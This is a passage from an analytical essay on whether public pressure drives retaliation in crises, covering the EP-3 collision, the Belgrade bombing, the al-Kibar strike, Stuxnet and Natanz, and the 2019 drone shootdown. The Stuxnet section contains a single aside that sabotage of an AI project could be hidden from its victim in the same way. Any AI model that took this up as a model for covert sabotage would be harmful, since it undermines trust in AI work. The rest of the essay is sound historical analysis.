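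Recovering the plane took longer. On May 7 the United States resumed its surveillance flights, and China responded by refusing to let the EP-3 fly home, although the Pentagon said that technicians could repair it there. American contractors had to cut it up and load the pieces onto a chartered Russian cargo plane, which carried out the last pieces on July 3. On June 30 China had sent a bill for about $1 million, partly for the cost of detaining the crew. The United States offered $34,567, and China rejected the offer.

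China made the United States take its aircraft home in pieces. This counts as retaliation for the renewed flights, but it was close to the mildest response available. The flights continued, though by late July Powell was telling reporters that Chinese pilots were intercepting them less aggressively.

### A martyr without a march

A senior foreign policy adviser told Shirk that China's leaders were tempted in the first days to hold large public rallies, but Jiang was clear from the start that nothing should do lasting damage to relations with the United States. A colonel told her that students would have demonstrated everywhere if the universities had not stopped them.

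The state press did little to encourage protest. People's Daily ran one story about the collision on its fourth page. Beijing Youth Daily had won an award from the party's Propaganda Department for its extensive coverage of the embassy bombing, but by April 3 it had printed only two short agency reports on the collision. On April 4 the front page of People's Daily carried a long article on public security that used the word "stability" eleven times. When several people tried to unfurl banners outside the US embassy the next day, police led them away.

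Internet users were much angrier, and some called for a boycott of American goods. The leaders channeled this anger into mourning Wang, whom Chinese reports praised as a heroic martyr. Jiang sent the defense minister, Chi Haotian, to visit Wang's widow. She also wrote to Bush and accused him of cowardice, and he answered with a letter of condolence. Honoring Wang let the government share the public's anger without gathering a crowd. Portraying him as a hero who had died defending his country also suited the government because it did not want people asking how close he had been flying to the American plane.

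Weiss's later work interprets the ban on protests as a signal of reassurance, and some of her evidence supports this. Chinese officials repeatedly told Prueher that the collision should not be seen as a major affair in US-China relations. Godwin adds that the absence of crowds, together with Jiang's departure, suggested that China would accept something less conspicuous than a full apology. There is less evidence that American officials paid much attention to the ban at the time. Their complaints were about unanswered telephone calls and access to the crew.

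### Why the leaders chose differently

Weiss compares what was at stake in the two crises, how likely the United States was to give way, and how easily protests might turn against the government. She considers the stakes roughly equal, since both cases involved Chinese sovereignty and neither seemed likely to lead to war. Protests were less dangerous to the government in 2001, when there was no Tiananmen anniversary a few weeks away and no recent shock like the Falun Gong demonstration. If that danger had been the deciding factor, the government should have been more willing to allow protests in 2001 than in 1999. It was less willing, so Weiss attributes the difference to the leaders' expectations about whether the United States would give way.

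Bush had called China a "strategic competitor" during his campaign, but in March 2001 he told the visiting vice premier, Qian Qichen, that the two countries could have good relations, and Qian went home pleased. A scholar in Shanghai told Weiss that China's leaders did not want the collision to undo this improvement. Washington was also slower to express regret than in 1999, when the American ambassador had done so within hours. In 2001 no American official did so until the third day. If crowds had filled the streets and Bush had refused to give way, the Chinese government would have had to explain to the protesters why it had failed.

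Weiss admits that more than one thing changed between the two crises, and several other differences could have produced the same ban.

The 2001 collision killed Wang, a serviceman on duty, whereas the 1999 bombing killed three journalists inside the Belgrade embassy. The collision was also easier to see as an accident, and most of the Chinese foreign policy experts Weiss interviewed regarded the bombing as more deliberate. She cautions that later state media coverage may have shaped their opinions. The colonel's remark suggests that people were angry enough to march anyway, so the smaller death toll probably made the ban easier to enforce rather than prompting it.

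One possible explanation, from the Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo, is that the government had simply learned from 1999, when protesters came close to overrunning the US embassy. Weiss replies that China's leaders already knew the danger from the anti-Japanese protests of the 1980s, and had banned similar protests in 1990 and 1996. Even so, the siege of the embassy may have made them take the danger more seriously.

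Holding the crew seems to have mattered more. In 1999 China had nothing the United States needed back, and protests were one of the few ways to put pressure on American officials. In 2001 it held 24 American service members, and Godwin thinks this let Jiang prolong the talks until he looked tough enough. Angry crowds would have added little to that leverage. They might also have led Americans, who remembered Tehran, to see the detention as a hostage crisis, and both governments were trying to avoid the word "hostage".

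China also had several international matters pending. It had agreed with the United States on terms for joining the World Trade Organization but was not yet a member. The Olympic committee would vote in July on Beijing's bid for the 2008 Games, and the Bush administration was about to decide on arms sales to Taiwan. Brookings' *The Surveillance Plane Crisis* listed the arms sales and the Olympic bid among the questions surrounding the settlement. Pictures of students stoning an embassy would not have helped China on any of these matters. No minutes show that the leaders weighed them, but they fit the wish for calm that Weiss's interviewees describe.

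These explanations are compatible with hers. A government that expected Bush to stand firm, held an American aircrew and wanted US goodwill had three reasons to keep students on campus. The comparison cannot show which of them would have been enough alone.

### How strong was the pressure on Jiang?

Some American observers thought the generals were driving Chinese policy or had given Jiang a false account of the collision. The Congressional Research Service found little evidence that the generals were in command. The Foreign Ministry led throughout. The Defense Ministry made its first statement on April 4, after Jiang had spoken, and it did not ask for an apology or an end to the flights. General Zhang Wannian, one of the most senior officers, was in Australia, where he reportedly promised that American officials could see the crew.

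Johnson saw some friction between the Foreign Ministry and the officers on Hainan. The ministry had told the Americans that they could see the crew on the second day, but the officers kept them waiting longer, and he concluded that one ministry's promises did not bind another. This is evidence of poor coordination, but it is far from showing that the military could make Jiang act against his wishes.

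Godwin believes that Jiang faced much the same political problem as in 1999 and had to look tough without breaking with the United States. Jiang's departure for South America on the fourth day of the crisis implies that he thought the problem manageable, since a leader who fears a revolt among his colleagues does not usually go abroad during a crisis. Public anger and elite opinion probably explain why he insisted on some form of apology and took eleven days to accept one, but no source shows that they pushed him toward force.

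### The charge of humiliation in Washington

Bush had a domestic audience too. Americans saw an aircrew held captive after a Chinese pilot had nearly killed them, and some media reports called them hostages. While China still held the crew, William Kristol and Robert Kagan wrote in the conservative magazine The Weekly Standard that Bush had humiliated the country. Godwin thinks such criticism from the president's own side pushed the administration toward a harder line.

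The harder line consisted mostly of warnings. On April 8 Powell said that "serious damage" to relations was beginning and that members of Congress were canceling trips to China. The next day Bush said three times in four minutes that relations could suffer. A White House official later claimed that these warnings had ended the standoff. Godwin doubts this, because China's negotiators became less flexible in the days that followed.

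American officials also worked to keep their own public calm. Bush told reporters that diplomacy takes time. Powell insisted on calling the collision an "accident" because the Chinese had not meant to bring the plane down. Johnson told a Chinese diplomat that if the two governments settled within a week, both could present the outcome as a success, but that every further day would hurt.

The crew came home to yellow ribbons. Some commentators complained that the letter sounded like an apology, but Johnson remembered the press coverage of the release as uniformly favorable, and Bush's team considered the affair a success. The charge of humiliation was strongest while China held the crew, and it lost most of its force when they returned.

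The administration did penalize China for the detention afterward by breaking off military contacts, and high-level defense talks did not resume until December 2002. Later in April Bush also offered Taiwan a large arms package. That decision was already due before the collision, so it is hard to say how much the crisis added to it.

### A weapons program named for May 1999

After the Belgrade bombing, Jiang promised that China would respond by becoming stronger. If he meant to do more than calm students, the armed forces should have received new money or weapons as a result.

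Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defense industry, describes a secret effort called the 995 project, after the year and month of the bombing. He says the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, responded to the attack by speeding up work on what Chinese strategists call "assassin's mace" weapons. These are meant to let a weaker military strike a stronger one's weak points. China has published neither the project's budget nor a list of its weapons, so its size is very hard to judge.

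The political scientist Fiona Cunningham focuses more on why China chose the weapons it did. She argues that crises with the United States showed China's leaders how little leverage they had, because their conventional forces were too weak and nobody would believe a nuclear threat over a limited dispute. The leaders therefore invested in precise conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and offensive cyber operations, which could threaten serious harm without nuclear weapons. She treats the embassy bombing as an important trigger for this search for leverage.

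A secret weapons program could satisfy generals and party rivals who wanted a harder line, because they would know about it. China's leaders could also expect it to give them better choices in the next crisis. It is still an odd substitute for retaliation, since it harms nobody when it begins and cannot satisfy students who have never heard of it.

### What the budgets show

The official spending totals below come from China's defense white papers, and the growth rates are calculated from those totals. China's legislature approves the budget each March, so the last column lists the most recent crisis the planners knew about by then.

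| Year | Official spending (billion yuan) | Growth | Latest crisis when the budget passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 72.0 | 13% | Taiwan Strait |
| 1997 | 81.3 | 13% | Taiwan Strait |
| 1998 | 93.5 | 15% | Taiwan Strait |
| 1999 | 107.7 | 15% | Taiwan Strait |
| 2000 | 120.8 | 12% | Belgrade |
| 2001 | 144.2 | 19% | Belgrade |
| 2002 | 170.8 | 18% | EP-3 |

Military spending was already growing fast before the embassy bombing. The legislature had passed the 1999 budget two months earlier, and growth slowed in the first budget after the bombing. Growth jumped in the 2001 budget, but the legislature passed it in March, a few weeks before Wang's death, so the EP-3 crisis cannot explain the jump. Spending grew slightly more slowly in the next budget, the first that could reflect the collision.

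The jump in 2001 could be a delayed effect of the Belgrade bombing, since new programs take time to absorb money. But the official totals are a crude measure. Outside analysts believe they leave out a lot of military spending, including many purchases of foreign weapons. The totals also include some of the compensation the military received for giving up its commercial businesses, which Jiang ordered in 1998.

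### Separating the causes

Many of the weapons that alarmed foreign observers around 2000 were unrelated to the embassy bombing. China had been buying Su-27 fighters from Russia since the early 1990s and received its first Russian Kilo submarines in 1995. Its own J-10 fighter first flew in 1998. China tested the DF-31, a long-range nuclear missile, in August 1999, but had been developing it since the 1980s. The DF-15, a short-range missile, was already in service when China fired several into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996.

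The 1991 Gulf War motivated these programs by showing Chinese officers what precision weapons could do to an army equipped much like their own. In 1993 the leadership told the armed forces to prepare for local wars fought with high technology.

The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 focused China's military build-up on the United States. China held missile exercises to intimidate Taiwan's voters, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, and China had no good way to threaten them. Soon afterward, China ordered two Russian destroyers armed with supersonic missiles designed to sink large ships. The first arrived in early 2000, so the purchase could easily have been mistaken for a response to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

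NATO's war over Kosovo is harder to separate from the embassy bombing because the bombing happened during the war. The air campaign, which the UN Security Council had not authorized, would have worried Chinese planners even if NATO had not bombed the embassy. In its defense white paper of October 2000, China added American "interventionism" to its list of complaints and concluded that it had to strengthen its ability to defend itself by military means. That language fits the Kosovo war at least as well as the three deaths in the embassy.

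Tensions over Taiwan also rose again in July 1999, two months after the bombing, when its president, Lee Teng-hui, described relations with the mainland as a "special state-to-state relationship" and China responded with military threats. Any decision to spend more on the military in late 1999 or 2000 could have been partly a response to Lee's statement.

The EP-3 collision had the least visible effect on China's military build-up. The Chinese military was able to study the plane, and the Congressional Research Service reported that observers speculated this could help it hinder later American surveillance. The crew had smashed much of the equipment before landing, and Johnson doubted that China learned much, though he acknowledged that better-qualified people disagreed with him. Neither the budget nor the known weapons programs show a clear change beginning with Wang's death.

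The Belgrade bombing therefore sped up China's build-up, but the direction of the build-up and most of the visible weapons came earlier. The name of the 995 project and the accounts of Cheung and Cunningham are good evidence that the bombing made some programs more urgent, especially those aimed at American weaknesses. China's quarrel with the United States over Taiwan would probably have led to many of these programs anyway, though perhaps later or with less money.

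Domestic pressure may have motivated the build-up, but the evidence is circumstantial. Jiang led the party and chaired the Central Military Commission, and in May 1999 some of his colleagues thought he was soft on the United States. Buying more weapons would have addressed that criticism without risking war or jeopardizing a trade agreement. The weapons also made military sense, so he might have approved them even without the protests.

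## Attacks left unacknowledged at Syria's reactor and Iran's Natanz plant

The Chinese public learned of the Belgrade bombing and the EP-3 collision almost at once, so neither crisis can show what Jiang Zemin would have done if the public had not known. Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor and the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz come closer to a test, because in each case the attacker, the victim or both hid part of what had happened, and the facts came out in stages. If publicity itself creates pressure to retaliate, the pressure should have grown with each disclosure.

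### Why enemies keep each other's secrets

During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent between 40,000 and 70,000 people to fight American aircraft from the air and the ground. US intelligence soon detected them, but the US government also kept their involvement secret. *Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) attributes this secrecy to both governments' fear of a larger war. If Americans had known that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, hawks would have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union.

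On this account, secrecy shields leaders from hawks at home and lets them signal to the enemy that they want to keep the fighting limited. In an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson describes this cooperation between rivals as tacit. He compares limited war to a play in which the rivals can see each other backstage but the domestic audience usually can't see them there.

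An attack is secret if the public does not know it happened, or takes it for an accident. It is an open secret if the press has reported it widely but the attacker will not confirm it. It is acknowledged once the attacker admits it. The victim decides separately what to admit, and may confirm an explosion while denying that anyone caused it.

In Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), the political scientist Dan Reiter asks why denying an open secret should matter. Carson answers that refusing to confirm it still signals restraint to the enemy. The refusal probably also helps the victim's leader, who has less to respond to because the attacker has made no public challenge.

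Jessica Weeks objects in the same roundtable that a leader who acts only in secret may look passive to voters. She thinks autocrats run less of this risk, because their key supporters know what the leader is doing in secret. But when an autocrat's own country is attacked, secrecy does little to calm those supporters.

Carson based his theory on long covert campaigns in wars that were already under way, and he says that states often keep isolated raids secret for other reasons. Applying the theory to the Syrian and Iranian cases therefore extends it beyond the kind of case it was based on, but Israel's planners in 2007 reasoned much as he does.

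### The strike on al-Kibar

In March 2007 Israeli agents copied about three dozen photographs from the computer of Syria's nuclear chief. The photographs showed North Korean workers at a reactor under construction at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) recounts that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to destroy the reactor. Bush preferred diplomacy, and Olmert decided that Israel would act alone.

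Israeli officials thought a less conspicuous attack would make retaliation less likely. Psychologists who had profiled President Bashar al-Assad for the Israeli military advised that he might let the strike pass if Israel did not claim it. Israeli officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial". Assad also had reason to say nothing because Syria had not declared the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Still, nobody was sure he would hold back. Defense Minister Ehud Barak wanted to wait until the army was ready for a Syrian reply, and the cabinet's resolution mentioned the possibility of war.

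Soon after midnight on September 6, eight jets dropped seventeen tons of explosives on the reactor, killing at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen. In *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, Heller (2018) reports that the pre-mission briefing said nobody should attribute the operation to Israel, to reduce the risk of all-out war.

Syria's state news agency broke the news of the raid, announcing that Israeli planes had entered Syrian airspace, dropped munitions on deserted land and fled from air defenses. On October 1 Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an "unused military building". Israel's military censor confirmed the attack the next day, as RUSI's *Israeli Attack on Syria* noted, but released nothing about the target, which was still only rumored to be a reactor. Syria's ambassador to the United Nations continued to insist that Israel had bombed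 nothing.

Assad said that Syria reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "missile for missile and bomb for bomb". VOA reported that he had political options in mind. He also used Israel's silence to his advantage, claiming that the Israelis were keeping quiet to hide an intelligence failure, according to Al Bawaba's *Assad* (2007).

Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, who wanted to protect the nuclear talks with that country, won the argument. The Bush administration briefed only 22 members of Congress before April 24, 2008, when it released photographs and a video of the reactor. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), an official explained the delay by saying that if the news had come out earlier, Syria "would feel great pressure to retaliate",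 and that this danger had since receded. Bush (2008) gave the same reason five days later in *The President's News Conference*.

Few governments have stated so plainly that publicity creates pressure to retaliate. But the explanation was also convenient for the administration, because Congress was angry. In *Statement by Chairman Reyes on Destruction of Syrian Nuclear Facility*, Reyes (2008) complained that he had spent eight months asking the administration to brief his whole committee. Rice's concern for the North Korean talks was unrelated to Syrian opinion.

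Assad answered the American photographs with another denial. In Reuters' *Syria's President Assad tells newspaper bombed site not nuclear*, he called the site incomplete and empty. Syria did not retaliate then, or after Israel admitted the strike in March 2018. By 2018 Syria had been in a civil war for seven years and Israel had bombed targets there well over a hundred times, so another admission could hardly have mattered.

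### Silence, weakness or embarrassment

Israeli officials credit their silence for Assad's restraint. His restraint fits their prediction, but one would also expect it from a state much weaker than its attacker. By Israel's account, Syria did not fire a single air-defense missile on the night of the attack. Assad had already kept out of the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia he supported.

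He had also put up with publicly known attacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Syria still weighs retaliation for Israeli raid* reported that Israeli warplanes had buzzed the presidential palace several times and bombed a suspected militant camp near Damascus in 2003. Israel announced the 2003 raid, and Syria complained to the UN Security Council. Iraq also did not strike back after Israel openly claimed the 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor, although Iraq was busy fighting Iran at the time.

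Under the earlier condition, suppose that retaliating was worth V = 2 to Syria and that the harm from Israel's response would have been C = 9. If Israel's silence kept the domestic political damage from restraint to D = 1, V + D was 3, well below C. If an Israeli announcement had raised D to 5, the total would have been 7, and Assad would still have held back. Silence prevented retaliation only if an announcement would have raised D above 7, and nothing known about Syrian politics in 2007 suggests that it would have.

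Syria cleaned up the site at night and under tarpaulins, blew up the remains on October 10, then covered the area with earth and put a new building on top. Weakness does not explain this secrecy, because a weak state that has lost citizens to foreign bombs usually wants the world to see the damage, as China did after its Belgrade embassy was bombed. Any retaliation would have drawn attention to the reactor Syria was trying to hide.

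Assad kept hiding the program until he fell in 2024. *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (Axios, 2026) reported that the new Syrian government disclosed stored nuclear material to the IAEA in July 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the agency found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. An open quarrel with Israel in 2007 could have brought inspectors looking for the material.

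Assad also had something to gain from calm. In April 2007 he had told Turkey that he was willing to hold secret peace talks with Israel, and indirect talks began in February 2008.

Syria probably held back mostly because it was weak, and denied the facts because it was embarrassed. Silence abroad made the denials easier to keep up. Israel asked Egypt and Jordan to say nothing, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* contrasts the near-total lack of foreign comment with the outcry over Osirak. Andrew Tabler, an American analyst who was in Damascus, told Makovsky that people there believed the government. That is one man's impression of a police state, but it suggests that few Syrians thought they had anything to avenge.

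### Natanz, from malware to explosions

The attacks on Natanz offer a better comparison, because the same government faced several of them with different degrees of publicity.

| Attack | How it became public | Iran's account | Iran's open reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Security companies analyzed the malware | Limited trouble with some centrifuges | None |
| Explosion, July 2020 | Iran reported an "incident", and satellite images showed the damage | Sabotage, after seven weeks | None |
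| Explosion and blackout, April 2021 | Iran reported it that day, and Israeli media credited Israel | "Nuclear terrorism" | Enrichment to 60 percent |

Natanz enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in high-speed centrifuges. The Stuxnet malware targeted the industrial controllers running the centrifuges, changed their speed until some broke, and hid the changes from the operators. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. American officials later told The New York Times that they had wanted Iran's engineers to blame themselves. While the engineers did so, Iran's government did not know there was an attack to retaliate for. Sabotage of an AI project might be hidden from its victim in the same way.

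A Belarusian security company found the malware in June 2010, and by September outside experts were saying it was aimed at Iran's nuclear program. Iranian officials admitted it had infected thousands of computers but denied serious harm. In November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded that it had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges, which made the damage sound small and gave the public less to be angry about.

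Iran may still have retaliated. From late 2011, hackers whom American prosecutors later tied to the Iranian state flooded American banks' websites with traffic. A leaked US intelligence memo from 2013 described this as retaliation for Western action against the nuclear program. Iran denied involvement, so the attacks cannot have been meant to satisfy ordinary Iranians. They may have satisfied officers who knew about them, or Iran may have wanted to deter more sabotage.

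On July 2, 2020, an explosion wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran's nuclear agency first described an incident at a shed under construction. Satellite images soon showed which building it was, and the agency admitted significant damage. Iran's security council said it knew the cause but would not reveal it yet, which postponed the question of how to respond. In August the agency's spokesman called it sabotage. Iran said it would build a new hall in the mountains nearby. It did not openly retaliate, although it had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq that January. The public knew of the explosion and had good reason to suspect Israel, so publicity alone was not enough to make Iran retaliate openly.

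### The answer of April 2021

On April 11, 2021, an explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment hall at Natanz. An Iranian spokesman described an accident in the electrical network, but within hours Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, called it "nuclear terrorism". Israeli media, citing intelligence sources, attributed the attack to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Five days earlier, Iran and the other parties to the 2015 nuclear agreement had opened talks in Vienna on bringing the United States back into the agreement.

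The pressure in Tehran came mostly from other politicians and the press. The hard-line newspaper Kayhan wanted Iran to leave the talks and strike back at Israel. A senior member of parliament said on television that the explosion had ruined thousands of centrifuges, while the government played down the damage. A presidential election was two months away. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif promised revenge on Israel but warned that walking out of the talks would be falling into its trap.

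On April 13 Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, up from 20. Weapons need about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60 percent. President Hassan Rouhani called the decision an answer to the attackers' malice. He said they had wanted Iran to negotiate with empty hands, but its hands were full. Within days the IAEA confirmed that enrichment to 60 percent had begun in a smaller, above-ground plant at Natanz.

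Enriching uranium to 60 percent let Iran retaliate without using force and gave its negotiators something to trade, which suited a government that wanted to look strong and continue talks. Domestic pressure may have hastened the step. But Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said in February, seven weeks before the explosion, that the country might go to 60 percent if it needed to. It seems more likely that the sabotage gave the government an occasion for a move it was already considering than that a public outcry forced it to act.

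The comparison with 2020 does not isolate the effect of publicity either. In July 2020 Iran had no talks in progress and could hope that the American election would bring in a friendlier president. By April 2021 it was in negotiations, where a dramatic step could help it. The second attack was more widely publicized, but Iran also had more to gain by responding.

### How the secrets came out

An attack stays secret only while everyone who knows about it has a reason to keep quiet. American officials began leaking within weeks of the 2007 strike on Syria's reactor, and members of Congress who felt slighted pushed for more disclosure. By late October the Institute for Science and International Security had published commercial satellite images of al-Kibar, and newer images showed that the building was gone, which made Syria's demolition of it evidence too.

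Governments find it harder to get security companies to keep a secret. The people who exposed Stuxnet had no stake in whether Iran felt humiliated. The firm that found it was helping a customer whose computers kept restarting, and the researchers who analyzed the code did so publicly because other companies were at risk.

Attackers also tire of staying silent. For years Israel's censor let journalists report the al-Kibar strike only if they attributed it to foreign sources, according to Lawfare. In 2012 Gabi Ashkenazi, who had commanded the Israeli military during the raid, joked to an audience that he knew nothing about it but that "one shouldn't discuss everything". Jewish Ledger reported that Israel lifted the ban in 2018 partly because Olmert and Barak had books coming out.

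Israel said nothing officially about the al-Kibar attack for more than ten years. After the Natanz explosion of April 2021, Israeli media credited Mossad within a day, and Defense Minister Benny Gantz called for an investigation into the leaks. Two months later Yossi Cohen, the recently retired head of Mossad, told an Israeli interviewer that the centrifuge hall no longer looked the way it used to.

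## Iran's 2019 shootdown of a US drone and the weight of casualties

Iran did not openly retaliate for the Natanz explosion of July 2020, which it said killed nobody. A year earlier, the United States had faced a similar choice after Iran shot down one of its drones. The loss was public from the first day, and Iran openly claimed responsibility. President Donald Trump came close to bombing Iran but called off the strikes, saying they might kill 150 people over the loss of an unmanned drone. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed one American, and US jets struck back within two days. The contrast suggests that deaths create more pressure to retaliate than publicity does, although other circumstances had also changed in those six months.

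### A drone with nobody aboard

The United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, and in the spring of 2019 it blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers near the Gulf. U.S. Central Command (2019), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, reported that an Iranian missile hit a Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk at about 11:35 p.m. GMT on June 19, early on June 20 in Iran. The aircraft was a large, high-altitude surveillance drone that cost at least $130 million. Central Command said it was in international airspace, but Iranian officials said in statements collected by The Iran Primer that it had entered Iran's airspace and ignored radio warnings.

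Trump played the incident down that day, telling reporters that nobody had been in the drone and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". He also suggested that an Iranian general had done something "loose and stupid", which would have made the attack a blunder he could overlook.

The next day Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Iranian general who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' missile and air forces, said his men could have shot down an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard. They had chosen the drone only to send a message to Washington, according to IRNA's *IRGC commander*. The Washington Times (2019) noted that his account undercut Trump's idea that a rogue officer had shot down the drone.

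Browne and Bozorgmehr (2019), in *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane*, quoted an American official who confirmed that a P-8 was nearby but said it was in international airspace. They noted that a P-8 normally carries nine people. Roque, writing for the defense publisher Janes, reported that the P-8 photographed the drone's destruction. It is harder to know whether Iran deliberately spared the crew. Hajizadeh claimed it had a day after Trump said how much a crew would have mattered, so he had an obvious reason to take credit for restraint. But if he was telling the truth, both governments thought that destroying a machine carried less risk of war than killing people.

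### When did Trump hear about the 150?

Trump (2019) wrote in *Tweets of June 21, 2019* that the military had been "cocked & loaded" to hit three sites the night before. He said he asked how many people would die, a general answered 150, and he stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due because it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

Trump's tweet described stopping an operation, but in an interview with NBC the same day he described declining to start one. DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019) reported him as saying that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air yet. Fortune (2019) quoted him as saying that the deaths would have come within half an hour "after I said go ahead".

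Other accounts put both the approval and the estimate earlier:

- Associated Press (2019) observed that a president would normally get a casualty estimate long before the last few minutes.
- Officials quoted in a press report that Small Wars Journal reposted said Trump had heard the figure of up to 150 earlier that day. In the evening he asked about the risks again while his national security adviser, John Bolton, argued for the strikes.
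- Mark Esper, who took over the Pentagon later that month, wrote in his memoir that the military had marked which options would probably kill Iranians. According to Iran Times (2022), he recalled that Trump approved the deadliest one and canceled it hours later.
- Iran Times (2021) summarized a New York Times reconstruction in which Trump had approved the strikes hours before, and jets were already flying when he called them off.

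Bolton also writes in his memoir that a White House lawyer took the casualty estimate to Trump shortly before the planned strikes. That would explain how Trump could hear it late even though the Pentagon had produced it early. Most of the evidence indicates that he approved an attack, probably after officials had told him people would die, and then changed his mind.

If so, the estimate alone cannot explain the reversal. Trump had campaigned against wars in the Middle East, and The New York Times reported that the Fox News host Tucker Carlson had warned him that he could lose reelection if he went to war with Iran. Domestic pressure can evidently favor restraint. D, the domestic penalty for restraint in the earlier condition for retaliation (V + D > C), would be low or even negative in such a case, because some of the leader's supporters would punish him for striking. The 150 deaths would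 also have raised C, since they would have given Iran far more reason to hit back.

Some hawks thought the cancellation looked weak. MPR News' *Bolton defends Trump's canceled Iran strike* (2019) reports that Bolton, who had wanted the strikes, told Iran not to mistake prudence for weakness. Raw Story's *Pence and Pompeo described as 'Warhawks'*, drawing on a later book, reports a fear that the canceled strike had encouraged Iran to attack Saudi oil facilities that September. By October, Esper was showing Trump a chart of estimated casualties for each option.

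### A cyberattack in place of bombs

Trump still wanted to punish Iran for shooting down the drone. His administration added sanctions, and within days American newspapers reported that the military had carried out a cyberattack on Iran. Officials told The New York Times in August that the cyberattack had hurt Iran's ability to target oil tankers.

Healey and Jervis (2020) would call this a pressure release. They argue that in times of relative peace, cyber operations help stabilize crises because they give leaders a way to act without killing anyone. They do not expect this to hold in every situation, and they describe other mechanisms, including a "spark", in which a cyber operation helps start a conflict.

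An operation cannot reassure the public if it stays secret, but Americans learned from press reports that Trump had acted, while Iran had no burned buildings or deaths to respond to.

### One death near Kirkuk

On December 27, 2019, more than thirty rockets hit K-1, an Iraqi base near Kirkuk. They killed Nawres Hamid, an American interpreter who worked for a military contractor, and wounded several US soldiers. The United States blamed Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia that Iran supports. Two days later American jets bombed five of the militia's sites in Iraq and Syria and killed at least 25 people.

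One reading is that the United States retaliated for the Kirkuk attack because it killed Hamid, an American. US officials had counted eleven attacks on bases housing US personnel in about two months, and had not bombed anyone over the earlier ones. They had also not responded with a military strike to the attack on Saudi oil facilities. Hamid's death was the clearest difference between the Kirkuk attack and those that came before it.

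The administration had partly drawn this line itself. In June, The Washington Post reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo was privately warning Iran that the death of even one American would bring a military response. In mid-December he warned publicly of a "decisive" response if Iran or its allies harmed Americans. Leaving Hamid's death unanswered would therefore have carried an audience cost on top of any anger about the death itself.

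The accumulated attacks probably mattered too. Officials cited the whole series to justify the airstrikes, and after ten attacks a government has more reason to think that restraint would lead to another. The Kirkuk barrage was also unusually large, so it might have drawn a harsher response even if every rocket had missed. Bombing a militia in Iraq and Syria was less dangerous than bombing Iran, so C was lower than in June.

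The best explanation is that the death of an American contractor in December determined when the United States struck, and that the earlier attacks made its leaders more willing to strike hard. Proportionality explains less. In June Trump balked at killing an estimated 150 people over an attack that had killed no one, but in December he accepted about 25 deaths in response to one. A few days later he had General Qassem Soleimani, Iran's best-known commander, killed in Baghdad.

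Even many deaths do not guarantee a strike. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States, already fighting in Vietnam, sent a large naval force to the area, but President Richard Nixon did not order a strike.

The United States publicly lost another drone in March 2023, after two Russian fighters harassed an MQ-9 over the Black Sea. The Pentagon released a video and said the jets had dumped fuel on the drone and one had hit its propeller. Russia denied any contact. The operators had to bring the drone down in the sea. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted the United States to shoot down Russian jets that threatened its aircraft, but the administration summoned Russia's ambassador and continued its drone flights. The response fits the pattern of 2019, but it is a weak test of how much casualties matter, because an American president would have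 been wary of firing on Russian jets even if a crew had died.

### Wargames that changed only the aircraft

Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate how having a crew aboard affects retaliation. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. The jet had a crew, but its pilot was also killed, and Russia had already lost a drone to Turkey.

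In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell. Each team had half an hour to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighboring ally. The scenario was the same for every team except for the aircraft. Four teams had lost an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three had lost an MC-12 plane and its crew of four.

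None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft did. Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If three teams would have chosen a strike whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of putting all three in the crewed group.

The discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. Players who had lost a crew talked about duty to the dead. An Army colonel said, "The gloves are off," but the players still tried to limit the violence. One team overruled a member who wanted to position forces before using them, then chose a single missile site as its target.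 Another chose to hit military hangars to limit casualties.

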